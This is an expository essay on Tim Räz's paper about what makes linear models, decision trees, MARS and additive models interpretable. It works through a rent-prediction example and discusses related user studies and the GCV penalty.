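# Tim Räz's "ML Interpretability: Simple Isn't Easy": what makes simple models understandable

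## What Räz asks, and what he means by understanding a model

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which people can understand a model that a computer has fitted to data. Computer scientists studied it before the recent rise of deep neural networks, but those networks have made it more prominent because they are behind many of the field's successes and are black boxes. A scientist can read every parameter of such a network and still not know what it has learned from its data. Most philosophers who write about interpretability have started from these networks or from the methods engineers use to explain their outputs. In *ML interpretability* (2024), Tim Räz, a philosopher at the University of Bern, instead starts from four kinds of model that practitioners already regard as understandable, at least to some degree, and asks what makes them understandable.

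The paper's subtitle, "Simple Isn't Easy", refers to the difficulty of saying what makes simple models understandable, not to any difficulty in understanding them. Räz accepts that a linear model, whose output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs, is highly interpretable. He accepts the same of a small decision tree, which sorts cases by yes-or-no questions and predicts one fixed value for each resulting group. But he argues that what makes them interpretable is rather different, because people understand a linear model in one way and a tree in another, and no single property or scale covers both. He calls this the "pessimistic" upshot. The "optimistic" one is that we can say fairly clearly what it means to understand each kind of model separately, and that some patterns recur from one kind to the next.

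Räz is responding to doubts about the notion of interpretability itself. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called the task of interpretation underspecified and questioned whether even linear models deserve to be called interpretable. The philosopher Maya Krishnan questioned whether interpretability is an important problem in its own right. If nobody could say clearly what interpretability means for the models that practitioners find easy, there would be little hope of saying what it means for neural networks. Räz also credits the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who urges engineers to build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards.

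The University of Bern's page *Dr. Tim Räz* lists him as a postdoctoral research fellow on a project called "Improving Interpretability". He came to machine learning from the philosophy of science and mathematics, and his papers on PhilSci Archive include one on Euler and the bridges of Königsberg and another on the geometry of honeycombs. The first version of *ML Interpretability* (Räz 2022) went online as a preprint on 24 November 2022, and *Studies in History and Philosophy of Science* published the final version on 3 January 2024. The published paper has two upshots instead of the preprint's one, but the thesis is the same. Räz mostly added groundwork, including an argument that understanding why a model behaves as it does presupposes understanding what it does.

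### Supervised learning

All four models come from supervised learning, in which a computer learns from examples with known answers. For example, a housing office might want to estimate a flat's monthly rent from its floor area and distance from the city centre. It has records of 500 flats, each pairing an input x (the area and distance) with an output y (the rent the tenant pays). These flats are a sample from a larger population whose exact make-up nobody knows. The office wants a function f that takes any area and distance and returns a rent close to the true one. Räz investigates our understanding of this f, which is called the predictor function.

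The loss function measures how close f comes to the actual prices. A common choice is the squared error. If f returns 1,420 euros for a flat that costs 1,500, the error is 80 and its square is 6,400; if f is 10 euros off on the next flat, the square is only 100. The loss is the average of these squares over all the flats. To find f, the office first picks a type of model, such as a linear one, which fixes the general form of the function but leaves certain numbers, called parameters, open. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the loss on the data as small as it can.

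A small loss on the training records proves little, since the office already knew those rents. Räz describes the usual remedy in a later chapter, *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024). The office splits its records, trains on perhaps 400 of them and measures the loss on the 100 it held back. If f predicts rents well for flats that weren't used to build it, it generalizes.

The opposite failure is overfitting. Suppose f returns the exact rent for all 400 training flats. One of them was cheap because the landlord let it to his nephew, so f predicts a similarly low rent for a new flat of nearly the same size and location. The training loss is zero, but the test loss is high. Decision trees are prone to this. Räz points out that a tree with no limit on its number of questions can fit any finite dataset perfectly. He adds that a tree of that size can match arbitrarily complicated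 functions, which nobody could grasp, so here poor generalization and poor interpretability have a common source. They are different faults, though, because a function can be easy to grasp and still predict badly.

Räz considers only regression, where inputs and outputs are continuous quantities such as areas and rents. He treats f as an ordinary mathematical function and leaves out probabilities.

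### Functional interpretability

Räz asks only about understanding *of* a model, which differs from understanding *with* a model. Economists might use the office's model to learn about the housing market, for example whether distance really lowers rents, and that would be understanding with a model. Räz sets aside whether the model captures anything about actual flats.

Räz also considers the model only after training, with its parameters fixed. He has studied elsewhere, in work on deep learning, how a learning algorithm arrives at those parameters.

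Räz also distinguishes a model's predictor function from the inner workings that compute it. Two programs that return the same rent for every possible flat have the same predictor function, even if they calculate the rent by different steps. Räz asks about the function. He admits that the line between function and inner workings is not always sharp, and he looks inside a model where that helps someone see what the function does.

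Finally, Räz wants to understand the whole function. Most methods of explainable AI, which aims to make opaque models more transparent, deal with single predictions, such as why the model predicted 1,420 euros for a particular flat. A tenant may be told, correctly, that it was mostly because of the distance, and still have no idea what f predicts for large flats at the edge of town.

After these exclusions, Räz is left with what he calls functional interpretability, the degree to which a person understands the predictor function as a whole. Drawing on a distinction from the philosopher Carlos Zednik, he says it concerns *what* a model does, rather than how it does it or why, where "why" means how the model's behaviour relates to the world.

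One of Räz's reasons for caring about something so narrow is that supervised models exist to make predictions, and nobody understands such a model without knowing, to some extent, what it predicts. Other understanding builds on this. Understanding why the rent model behaves as it does means understanding how its predictions relate to real flats, and nobody can study that relation without already knowing something about the predictions. The argument seems right, but it requires only some knowledge of the predictions. To ask why f marks down flats beyond five kilometres, an analyst has to know that it does, but she need not know the rest of f. The argument therefore shows that knowing what a model does comes first, but not that this knowledge has to be global.

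The other reason is that a model's predictions matter to nearly everyone involved, including policymakers and the people a decision affects as well as the builders, and a person has to know what a prediction is to challenge it. A tenant who contests one estimate may need only that estimate. The whole function becomes relevant when a tenant compares estimates, for example because a similar flat two streets away got a lower one, or when a policymaker must approve the rule before the office has applied it to anybody.

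Even full knowledge of f would not give such people everything they ask for. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Beisbart and Räz (2022) observe that people affected by a decision mainly want a justification, which requires some explanation of the decision but not a complete account of how the system works. In his later chapter, Räz warns against inferring that the inner workings are irrelevant to these people. Even if someone asks only about a model's outputs, the best explanation may have to draw on its parameters or training. This fits the narrow notion well enough, since the person still wants to understand the function, and knowing about the inner workings can help with that.

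### Grasping

Räz explains interpretability in terms of understanding, so that a highly interpretable model is one that people understand to a high degree. To clarify what understanding is, he draws on the philosophy of science, where philosophers long treated it as a mere psychological by-product of explanation and have only more recently studied it as a topic of its own. He focuses on the component of understanding called grasping, which is the ability to reason with a representation, manipulate it or foresee its behaviour.

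Räz recognizes that defining understanding as grasping could just replace one vague word with another. Grasping can't be merely the feeling of understanding, because people can have that feeling without understanding anything. It must be something people can teach, acquire and check. So he looks for usable criteria and finds two in the literature.

One comes from Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*. On their account, to understand something is to be able to make correct what-if inferences about it. Anyone can test this by asking the person questions and checking the answers. For the rent model, one could ask what f would return if this flat were ten square metres larger, or twice as far out. Räz uses "manipulation" to mean changing an input and following the output. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski have something wider in mind. Their example is Thomas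 Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, in which agents of two kinds move house when too few of their neighbours are of their own kind. For them, understanding such a model includes knowing how its results change when one alters its assumptions. Räz's functions are fixed, so only the inputs vary.

Räz takes the other criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. In their sense, a person grasps a representation to the extent that she can anticipate its qualitative consequences without calculating. For example, someone who has seen a plot of f may say at once, without working out any values, that rents fall steeply over the first few kilometres and then level off. Pictures are one way to get this foresight, and Räz uses them often.

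Räz presents the two criteria together without discussing whether a model can meet one and fail the other. It seems that it can. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski count a scientist's tools as part of whatever does the understanding, so what matters is which inferences a modeller and a computer can make together. But then anyone with a laptop and a trained neural network could answer every what-if question about the network's function by typing in the input and reading off the output. Black boxes would be perfectly interpretable in the functional sense, which is absurd. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski can partly answer this objection, because they also say that a person who merely runs a simulation, and could not tell what would happen if someone changed parts of it, understands it only shallowly. However, that answer appeals to the inner workings, which Räz has set aside. He can rule the case out by de Regt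 and Dieks's criterion, which requires foresight without calculation, because the laptop's owner cannot say in advance, even roughly, how the network will respond across a range of inputs. His account therefore depends on this criterion more than his short introduction of it suggests.

Räz treats understanding as a matter of degree, so he can say that a decision tree becomes less interpretable as it grows. If understanding were yes-or-no, he would have to say how many questions a tree can have before it stops being interpretable, and it is hard to see what could justify any particular number. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski similarly think that a person understands more when she can make more correct what-if inferences, and more precise ones. This does not yet give us a way to compare different kinds of model. A tree with five questions is easier to grasp than one with fifty, but that doesn't tell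 us whether it is easier to grasp than a linear model with twelve inputs.

### Leaving the world out

Philosophers commonly count accuracy, the fit between a representation and the thing it represents, as a further dimension of understanding. Räz sets accuracy aside, so a person can understand f even if f is wrong about flats. But the person's inferences about f still have to be right. Someone who is sure that f rises with distance, when it actually falls, does not understand f.

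Suppose all 500 records came from subsidised housing. The office staff might know f inside out, and so have an excellent understanding by Räz's measure, yet be badly wrong about the open market. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski warn that people easily mistake skill in handling a model for insight into what it models, especially when the skill comes with a sense of understanding. A transparent model is plausibly more dangerous in this respect than an opaque one, because users of an opaque model are less likely to feel that they have understood anything. Räz also places instability outside his notion of understanding, though he grants that it is a problem. Small changes in the training data can produce a different tree, so two offices with slightly different samples might end up with two perfectly clear trees, with different factors driving rents in each.

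How much the omission matters to science depends on an open dispute. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski hold that understanding a model is necessary, but not sufficient, for understanding anything with it. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues, as Beisbart and Räz report, that what usually limits understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of insight into how the model relates to its target. In her case study, scientists who know little about a neural network that identifies melanoma can still use it to understand melanoma better, provided the link is good. *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, by Räz and Beisbart, argues against her that our poor understanding of deep networks does limit what we can understand with them. If Sullivan is right, scientists need functional interpretability less than Räz supposes. The tenant would still need it, because she has to live with what f returns whether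 or not f represents the market accurately.

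## How to read a linear model and a decision tree

Suppose the housing office trains a linear model and a small decision tree on its rent records. Räz goes through the properties that make each kind of model easy to understand, then asks whether they are the same.

### The linear model

A linear model has the form

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

Here X₁ to Xₙ are the inputs, each w is a weight, and β is the constant, called the intercept. Suppose the learning algorithm arrives at

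rent = 500 + 20 × area − 50 × distance

with the area in square metres and the distance in kilometres. A flat of 60 m² that lies 4 km from the centre gets 500 + 1,200 − 200 = 1,500 euros.

The weights have a plain meaning, since each extra square metre adds 20 euros and each extra kilometre subtracts 50. The model is also additive, so no input changes the effect of another. We can work out what the area contributes without knowing the distance, then add the two contributions. The same change in an input also has the same effect everywhere, so an extra 10 m² adds 200 euros to both a studio in the centre and a large flat on the outskirts. Only linear functions behave like this. Finally, f has a simple shape. With two inputs, its graph is a tilted plane. With more inputs, nobody can draw the whole graph, but Räz finds it implausible that this alone would make the model uninterpretable.

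Because the slopes are constant, a person can infer the whole function from its behaviour around one point. Suppose an analyst can't see the formula but can try out inputs. She gets 1,500 euros for 60 m² and 4 km, 1,520 for 61 m² and 4 km, and 1,450 for 60 m² and 5 km. From these three outputs she can work out both weights and the intercept, and so the rent of every possible flat, but only if she already knows that the model is linear. A neural network could return the same three rents and any rents at all for other flats. Räz lists local changes and the form of the function side by side as ways to grasp a linear model, though he allows that the properties on his list overlap. Here the first depends on the second, because local changes reveal the rest of the function only to someone who knows its form.

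The size of a weight depends on the units of its input. If the office measured distance in metres, the weight would be −0.05 and f would return exactly the same rents, so the 50 in the formula doesn't mean that distance matters more than area. Engineers often rescale all inputs to a common range before training, and Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that this can make a model harder to interpret because it changes the units.

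Lipton has more serious doubts, because a person can follow a sum of two terms but not of two thousand. He suggests that a linear model with enough inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Räz accepts the point about size but replies that it applies to every kind of model. Engineers can reduce the problem by training sparse models, in which most weights are zero, so people can ignore the corresponding inputs.

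Lipton also warns that weights can be fragile. In his example, a model may link vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and immunodeficiency. The rent model could change similarly if the office added the number of rooms as an input. Large flats usually have more rooms, so part of the 20 euros per square metre might shift to the weight for rooms. Räz grants that this is a real problem but says it concerns the relation between the model and the world, which he has set aside. That seems right, because the old and new rent models are both definite functions, and a person can grasp either without knowing which describes the market better.

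Räz gives the same reply to Lipton's point that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of more complex ones, but it is less convincing here. Suppose the office replaces distance with the logarithm of the travel time divided by the district average. The model is still linear in this new input, but a tenant can no longer tell from the weight how her rent would change one kilometre further out, and her question is about f, not about the housing market. Whether a linear model is easy to grasp therefore depends on whether people can reason with its inputs.

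Räz doesn't test this on people, but other researchers had already done so for linear models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people saw apartments on the Upper West Side of New York and a linear model of their prices. Some people got a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others got one with eight. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others saw only its predictions. For typical apartments, both models gave the same rounded price, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

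In the first experiment, 1,250 participants practised on ten apartments and then guessed what the model would predict for new ones. Those who saw the two-input model with its weights guessed more accurately than the other groups, by a margin far too large to be due to chance (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. In both, the people who saw all eight weights guessed less accurately than everyone else, including those who saw no weights, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

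Eight inputs are very few by the standards of machine learning, so Lipton's worry about size seems to apply to much smaller models than his talk of high-dimensional ones suggests, at least for laypeople. But participants had to predict an exact price for one apartment at a time. Someone who can see all eight weights may know exactly how much another bathroom adds and still get the sum wrong. The result is therefore better evidence about people's ability to carry out the model's calculation than about their ability to foresee results without calculating, which is what Räz's account requires.

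People who could predict the model better were no better at estimating apartment prices. On typical apartments, those who saw a model with two visible weights followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw an eight-input black box, though everyone would have done better on average by following the model. The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this price less than people who didn't. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, the difference returned, except among people who saw a message pointing out the odd layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the display of weights distracted people from the apartment.

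Räz separates understanding a model from understanding the world with it. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people which of two models of Airbnb prices was more accurate, and found no evidence that the number of inputs shown made a difference. They take this to challenge the assumption that simpler models are more interpretable, but on Räz's definition it doesn't, because judging accuracy requires knowledge of the listings as well as of the function.

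The New York experiments also show how a linear form helps a skilled reader. The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment. They could see that the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however small the apartment, so they knew in advance where it would go wrong.

### The decision tree

Now suppose the office's tree first separates flats by distance and then by area:

| Distance | Smaller flats | Larger flats |
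|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 km | 1,400 euros (up to 60 m²) | 2,100 euros (above 60 m²) |
| Beyond 5 km | 1,000 euros (up to 80 m²) | 1,500 euros (above 80 m²) |

In the decision tree, going from 55 to 65 m² adds 700 euros to the prediction near the centre and nothing far from it. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. In the linear model, where the effect of size cannot depend on location, the same change adds 200 euros in both places.

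Räz discusses a simple and common type of tree called CART, short for classification and regression trees. Its predictor function is

f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ)

The tree divides the inputs into four regions Rᵢ and predicts cᵢ for every flat in Rᵢ. The indicator I equals 1 if the flat lies in the region and 0 otherwise. For a flat of 65 m² at 3 km, three of the four terms are zero and the other is 2,100.

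To find the regions, the algorithm tries every input and every value of that input in the data as a possible dividing line. For each candidate it predicts the average rent on either side and computes the loss. Take four flats at 2, 5, 6 and 9 km with rents of 1,900, 1,700, 1,100 and 900 euros. If the algorithm divides them after 5 km, the averages are 1,800 and 1,000, every prediction is off by 100, and the mean squared error is 10,000. If it divides them after 2 km or after 6 km, the error is more than 86,000. So it prefers 5 km, unless some division by area does better still. (Räz's published text has the algorithm averaging the inputs in each region. This must be a slip for the outputs, since an average of floor areas is not a rent.)

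The algorithm then repeats the search separately within each region, so the line for area can fall at 60 m² near the centre and at 80 m² further out. It stops when the tree reaches a set size, then prunes it by removing divisions that improve the fit too little to justify the extra complexity. If the line at 80 m² had hardly reduced the loss, pruning would remove it, and all flats beyond 5 km would get a single average rent.

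Such a tree is easy to grasp partly because f is constant within each region, so its graph looks like a set of flat steps. The regions also have short descriptions, such as "up to 5 km and above 60 m²". Räz takes this point from the standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, who note that an arbitrary division into rectangles could be complicated to describe. A CART tree avoids this because each region is described by the list of answers that leads to it. With ten inputs, one can still draw the tree but not the graph of f. Each prediction also comes from a sequence of yes-or-no questions, which people find natural. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman suggest that trees are popular in medicine because they resemble the way a doctor thinks.

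Räz notes that this last property belongs to the process and not to the function, which is supposed to be his subject. The difficulty goes a little further than he says. The office could write the same f as a tree that begins with area. This tree first separates flats at 60 m², then divides both groups at 5 km, and then divides the larger, distant flats again at 80 m². It has four questions and five regions instead of three and four, and it obscures the market's split into an inner and an outer zone. Both trees return the same rent for every flat, yet one is easier to grasp. So how easy a function is to grasp depends on how it is written down. Räz seems willing to accept this, since he says that the interpretability of trees is closely tied to their representation.

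Trees quickly become hard to grasp as they grow. A tree with ten questions on every path has 1,024 regions. A tenant could still trace her own flat through ten questions in a minute, but no one could hold the whole function in mind. Lipton separates the size of a tree from the effort of making one prediction with it, and Räz's notion depends on the size because it concerns the whole function. Having many inputs matters less, because people can ignore any input that the tree never uses.

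How to measure size is less obvious. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) remark in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that nobody would find a tree of 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one of five, but that it is unclear whether engineers should first reduce the number of nodes or the length of the paths. In their own experiments, which used sets of if-then rules, newly defined concepts affected people's performance more than repeated terms did, so a plain count of terms would be a poor measure of difficulty.

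Trees are unstable because each question depends on the ones above it. If changes to a few records make area a slightly better first question than distance, every question below it may change too. People in an office that retrains its model every year may therefore have to learn a new tree each time, whereas someone who understands the linear model can immediately understand new weights of 19 and −52.

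### Two paradigms

If interpretability were one thing, linear models and small trees should share whatever makes them interpretable. Räz first looks for a shared mathematical property. The rent tree isn't linear, continuous or smooth, because its prediction jumps by 700 euros at 60 m². It is monotone, which means that the output never changes direction as an input grows, but an equally small tree might not be. It could predict 1,400 euros up to 2 km, 1,000 from there to 5 km and 1,200 beyond. Only constant functions belong to both families. A tree without questions and a linear model whose weights are all zero each predict a single rent for all flats.

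Both rent models are linear within each of a few rectangular regions, a shared property that Räz doesn't discuss. The linear model has one region, and the tree has four, with every slope equal to zero. So the two families have something in common if we limit the number of regions. But Räz could reply that nobody grasps either model through this property. A reader gets all the information in the linear model from its slopes, but has to learn the borders and level of each region to understand the tree, where the slopes carry no information. His case for two kinds of understanding therefore rests on how people grasp the models and is compatible with the functions sharing a property.

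On Räz's account, people grasp a linear model through the form of the function, by considering each input's contribution separately and adding them up. They grasp a decision tree through the form of the partition. They first see how the tree divides all possible inputs into regions, then attach a prediction to each region. The tree's formula is also a weighted sum, but its terms are regions, so it helps only readers who already know what the regions are.

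This also means that people have to learn the tree in the opposite direction from the linear model, starting with the whole partition and working down to the values. An analyst who tries small changes around a flat of 70 m² at 3 km will find that neither area nor distance affects the tree's prediction. If she reasoned as she did with the linear model, she would conclude that every flat costs 2,100 euros. But she can't infer the tree's predictions in other regions from what she learns in one.

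Räz also says that trees become interpretable only when someone limits their size, whereas linear models "intrinsically do not overfit the data". Earlier in the paper he says only that linear models do not overfit to the same extent, and this weaker claim is the correct one. With area and distance as inputs, a linear model has three adjustable numbers and can't fit the quirks of 400 rents, while a tree with the same inputs can grow until nearly every flat has its own region. But if the office collects 399 inputs per flat, the linear model has 400 adjustable numbers, counting the intercept. It can then generally match all 400 training rents exactly, including the rent for the flat the landlord let to his nephew, even if the inputs are random numbers.

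This is a familiar result. Mattsson, Zachariah and Stoica note that a linear model with more inputs than data points can fit any training data perfectly, as long as the inputs are linearly independent. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) tell their students that overfitting generally occurs as the number of inputs approaches the number of observations. A perfect fit doesn't always lead to bad predictions, but the linear form does nothing to prevent them. Linear models need a limit on the number of inputs, just as trees need one on the number of questions. Räz's contrast on this point fails, but his other two don't depend on it.

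*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) gives some evidence that people read the two kinds of model differently. In the study, 24 students thought aloud while using weights or a tree to predict the output of a neural network. With weights, some students multiplied and added roughly, skipping the small terms, and others remembered only which inputs raised or lowered the result. With a tree, they traced a path down from the top question. This is close to Räz's contrast, though the experimenters partly guided the students. The findings also concern single cases, and someone can trace one path through a tree without grasping the whole partition.

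The researchers then tested 340 people on two datasets, one about wines and one about mushrooms, using yes-or-no questions that guessing would get right half the time. With the tree in view, people answered correctly for 78.7% of the mushrooms, but only 63.9% when they had to recall it. For wines, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 63.9%. People who learned weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in front of them. Neither format was better overall. The tree did better for mushrooms when people could see it (78.7% against 65.6%), and the weights did better for wines from memory (72.3% against 63.9%). Rawshan and colleagues attribute the tree's advantage partly to the mushroom data being less linear.

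These reversals make it hard to rank trees and linear models on a single scale. The comparison is not a clean test of Räz's thesis, though, because the trees and weights only approximated the network, and the researchers scored answers against the network. This matters most for their other task, in which people had to change one input to flip the output. For wines, people with weights succeeded in 43.6% of attempts and people with a tree in 26.8%, but someone could read the tree correctly and still fail because the tree did not match the network. The researchers had also excluded another 300 people who failed a basic comprehension check, so even these small models were not easy for everyone.

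Preferences also vary with the reader. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compares four ways of writing models for financial decisions. With each, people correctly answered 92 to 100% of questions about the effect of an input. Yet finance and risk professionals most often preferred a rule that gives directions, while AI researchers preferred rules that assign points. People's preferences are a poor guide to what they can understand, and Räz is right to look for criteria that others can check.

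Räz concludes that there are two paradigms of interpretability. In the linear paradigm, a model is highly interpretable because its function has a simple form, and in the tree paradigm, because its partition does. A tree's function may jump in ways that no short equation in area and distance would reveal. Räz later finds both paradigms in MARS, a more flexible model, where they remain distinct. In both paradigms, people grasp the function through its notation, an equation or a tree, and a picture helps them only in combination with that notation. Räz thinks philosophers of understanding have neglected this common feature.

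## How to read two more flexible models: MARS and generalized additive models

In the housing office's linear model, rents rise at a constant rate, and in its tree, they jump between fixed levels. Actual rents probably do neither, so Räz turns to two kinds of model that can follow the data more closely and asks how much interpretability they keep. One of them, MARS, also lets him check whether the linear and tree paradigms merge when a single model uses both.

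### MARS

MARS stands for multivariate adaptive regression splines. Friedman (1990) arrived at the method in *Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines* by modifying the algorithm that grows decision trees. MARS builds its models from bent lines, which are zero on one side of a point, called the knot, and rise in a straight line on the other. They come in mirrored pairs. With a knot at 60 m², the pair is (area − 60)₊ and (60 − area)₊, where the ₊ sets negative values to zero. For a flat of 80 m², the first equals 20 and the second 0. For a flat of 50 m², the first equals 0 and the second 10.

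Suppose the office trains such a model and gets

rent = 1,200 + 15 × (area − 60)₊ − 10 × (60 − area)₊ − 2 × (area − 60)₊ × (distance − 5)₊

A flat of 80 m² at 4 km costs 1,200 + 300 = 1,500 euros, because the last term is zero within 5 km. At 7 km the last term is −2 × 20 × 2 = −80, so the same flat costs 1,420 euros.

The algorithm starts with a constant. It then tries every pair of bent lines whose knot is an area or a distance in the data, up to 800 pairs for 400 flats. For each pair it refits all the weights, and it keeps the pair that reduces the loss most, here the one at 60 m². In later rounds it may also multiply a new pair by a term already in the model. Multiplying (area − 60)₊ by the pair at 5 km gives two products, one for flats over 60 m² that are more than 5 km away and one for flats over 60 m² that are closer. No input may occur twice in a product, so the area is never squared.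 The algorithm keeps adding terms until the model reaches a preset size or more terms stop helping. The default limit for a model with two inputs is 21 terms in the earth package (Milborrow 2021, *Notes on the earth package*).

By then the model usually overfits. In the pruning stage, the algorithm repeatedly removes the term whose removal raises the error least, and saves each smaller model as a candidate. In the example, it drops the product for larger flats within 5 km, where distance makes little difference to the rent. The algorithm then picks one of the candidates using a criterion called generalized cross-validation.

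Besides using differently shaped pieces, MARS keeps the old term when it adds new ones, whereas a tree algorithm replaces a region with its two halves. A MARS model can therefore contain a general effect of area and a separate correction for distant flats. Friedman points out that a tree cannot be additive in more than one input. A tree's notation makes its partition easy to see, but, as Friedman adds, nobody can tell from a tree whether its function is close to an additive one or involves complicated interactions.

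MARS has a similar problem at first. Its terms come out in the order in which the algorithm added them, and Friedman concedes that this list gives little insight. His solution is to collect the terms that involve the same inputs:

f(X) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + …

The first sum contains one function for each input that enters by itself, the second one function for each interacting pair, and so on. Friedman calls this the ANOVA decomposition, after the analysis of variance, a statistical method that separates effects in a similar way. In the rent model it has two parts besides the constant:

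| Inputs | Part of the function |
|---|---|
| Area | 15 × (area − 60)₊ − 10 × (60 − area)₊ |
| Area and distance | −2 × (area − 60)₊ × (distance − 5)₊ |

The regrouping lets a reader see at a glance that area has an effect of its own, that distance matters only in combination with area, and that the model uses no other input. This model has only four terms, so she could have seen this anyway, but she would need the regrouping for a model with twenty terms, eight of them involving area.

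Up to 60 m², each square metre adds 10 euros to the rent, whatever the distance. Above 60 m², each extra square metre adds 15 euros within 5 km, and 2 euros less for every kilometre beyond that. At 12.5 km, an extra square metre above 60 adds nothing to the rent, and further out it lowers the rent. At 15 km the model returns 1,100 euros for 80 m² and 1,000 euros for 100 m², which is absurd. Someone who notices this from the formula, before calculating any rents, has the sort of foresight that de Regt and Dieks require for grasping.

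But reading the parts one at a time can be misleading. A plot of the area part rises by 300 euros between 60 and 80 m², which is correct within 5 km, but at 7 km the difference is only 220 euros. Friedman avoids this mistake by plotting the joint contribution of two interacting inputs as a surface, which is the sum of their separate parts and their interaction. Räz writes that people investigate the parts of the decomposition separately, but this description is more accurate for inputs that don't interact.

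Interactions among three inputs are even harder to interpret. Friedman suggests drawing the surface for two of the inputs several times, each time with the third fixed at a different value. Räz thinks MARS is much easier to interpret when each interaction is limited to two inputs, and easier still when interactions are banned, which is the default in Milborrow's software.

### What a knot costs

The pruning stage leaves the office with a series of models, from large ones that fit the training rents closely to small ones that fit them loosely. It could test each on flats it held back, or refit each model 400 times, leaving out a different flat every time. Generalized cross-validation (GCV) is a cheaper substitute. Milborrow explains it as an approximation to the error the model would make on new data, and remarks that the name misleads because no cross-validation takes place. The formula in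 the textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman is

GCV = Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / (1 − C/N)², with C = r + cK

The numerator is the squared error on the N training flats. C is the effective number of parameters, r the number of linearly independent terms (counting the constant), K the number of knots and c the penalty per knot. The textbook sets c at 3, or at 2 if the model has no interactions. The rent model has four terms and two knots, so C = 4 + 3 × 2 = 10, and with 400 flats the formula raises the model's error by about 5%. If C were 100, the increase would be 78%.

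Räz finds both paradigms of interpretability in C. He associates the number of variables with linear models and the number of splits with trees, and a model becomes less simple as either number grows. So the simplicity that GCV rewards is a sum of two "parameters of simplicity". He thinks no theory determines how to weigh them against each other, so the modeller has to make a pragmatic choice, perhaps guided by accuracy.

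Which of two models with the same training error has the better GCV score can depend on the penalty per knot. For example, one model might have 4 terms and 6 knots (a constant and three products of two bent lines each), and the other 9 terms and 4 knots (a constant and both halves of four pairs). With a penalty of 2 per knot, C is 16 for the first and 17 for the second, so the first has the better score. With a penalty of 3, C is 22 for the first and 21 for the second, so the second does. With 400 flats, though, the better model's advantage is about half a per cent in either case, so the penalty decides the ranking only when the training errors are nearly equal.

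Friedman's reason for the penalty for knots has nothing to do with simplicity in Räz's sense, although the example, which follows the textbook formula, seems to support Räz. If someone had fixed the knots before looking at the rents, the number of terms would be the right measure of how freely the model could adapt to the data. But the algorithm uses the rents to place the knots. Choosing the best of 800 pairs makes the training error misleadingly low, much as fitting extra weights would, and the penalty corrects for this. Both parts of C therefore measure the model's freedom to fit noise.

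Wang, Zhao and Fan (2023), in *Degrees of Freedom*, measured this freedom directly. Their measure is

df = (1/σ²) Σᵢ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

where yᵢ is an observed output, ŷᵢ the model's fitted value and σ² the variance of the noise. It captures how closely the fitted values follow random variation in the data. For an ordinary linear model it equals the number of adjustable parameters. For trees with four regions and 100 data points, they obtained 11.8 when the algorithm had one input to search and 21.6 when it had ten. Those trees are the same size, and a person would presumably find them about equally easy to read. The measure nearly doubles because the algorithm searched harder. A number that behaves like this is useful for predicting errors on new data, but it is a poor guide to how well anyone can grasp the resulting function.

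There is also a problem with the exchange rate itself, since terms and knots can't vary independently in practice. Each round of the building stage selects one knot and adds two terms. Pruning can upset this proportion, but as Wang and colleagues found in the source code, two standard software packages don't count the remaining knots. They simply set K = (r − 1)/2. One of the packages is by Hastie and Tibshirani, two of the textbook's authors. Friedman's own formula has no separate count of knots either, because it charges for every term except the constant. Applied to the two models above, the three rules give these values of C:

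| Rule | 4 terms, 6 knots | 9 terms, 4 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook, charge of 2 | 16 | 17 |
| Textbook, charge of 3 | 22 | 21 |
| Software, charge of 2 | 7 | 17 |
| Software, charge of 3 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Friedman, charge of 2 | 10 | 25 |
| Friedman, charge of 3 | 13 | 33 |

The preference reverses only under the textbook rule. Under the other two, C depends only on the number of terms (assuming that no term duplicates others), so if two models have equal error, the one with fewer terms has the better GCV score whatever the charge. Raising the charge makes GCV favour smaller models, but doesn't make it trade splits for variables.

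In the version of MARS that Räz describes, every term except the constant is a bent line or a product of bent lines, so even a straight-line effect of area needs a knot. Each bent line combines the linear and tree ingredients, so it is hard to see how a modeller could use more of the linear ingredient and less of the tree ingredient.

Räz is more convincing when he calls the size of the charge pragmatic. Friedman describes a charge of 3 as "fairly effective, if somewhat crude" and bases it on simulations, in which accuracy hardly changed between 2 and 4. Within that range, an office that wants a shorter formula can raise the charge with little loss of accuracy. But for models without interactions, Friedman also cites a theoretical argument for a charge of 2, based on how much one additional knot can be expected to reduce the squared error.

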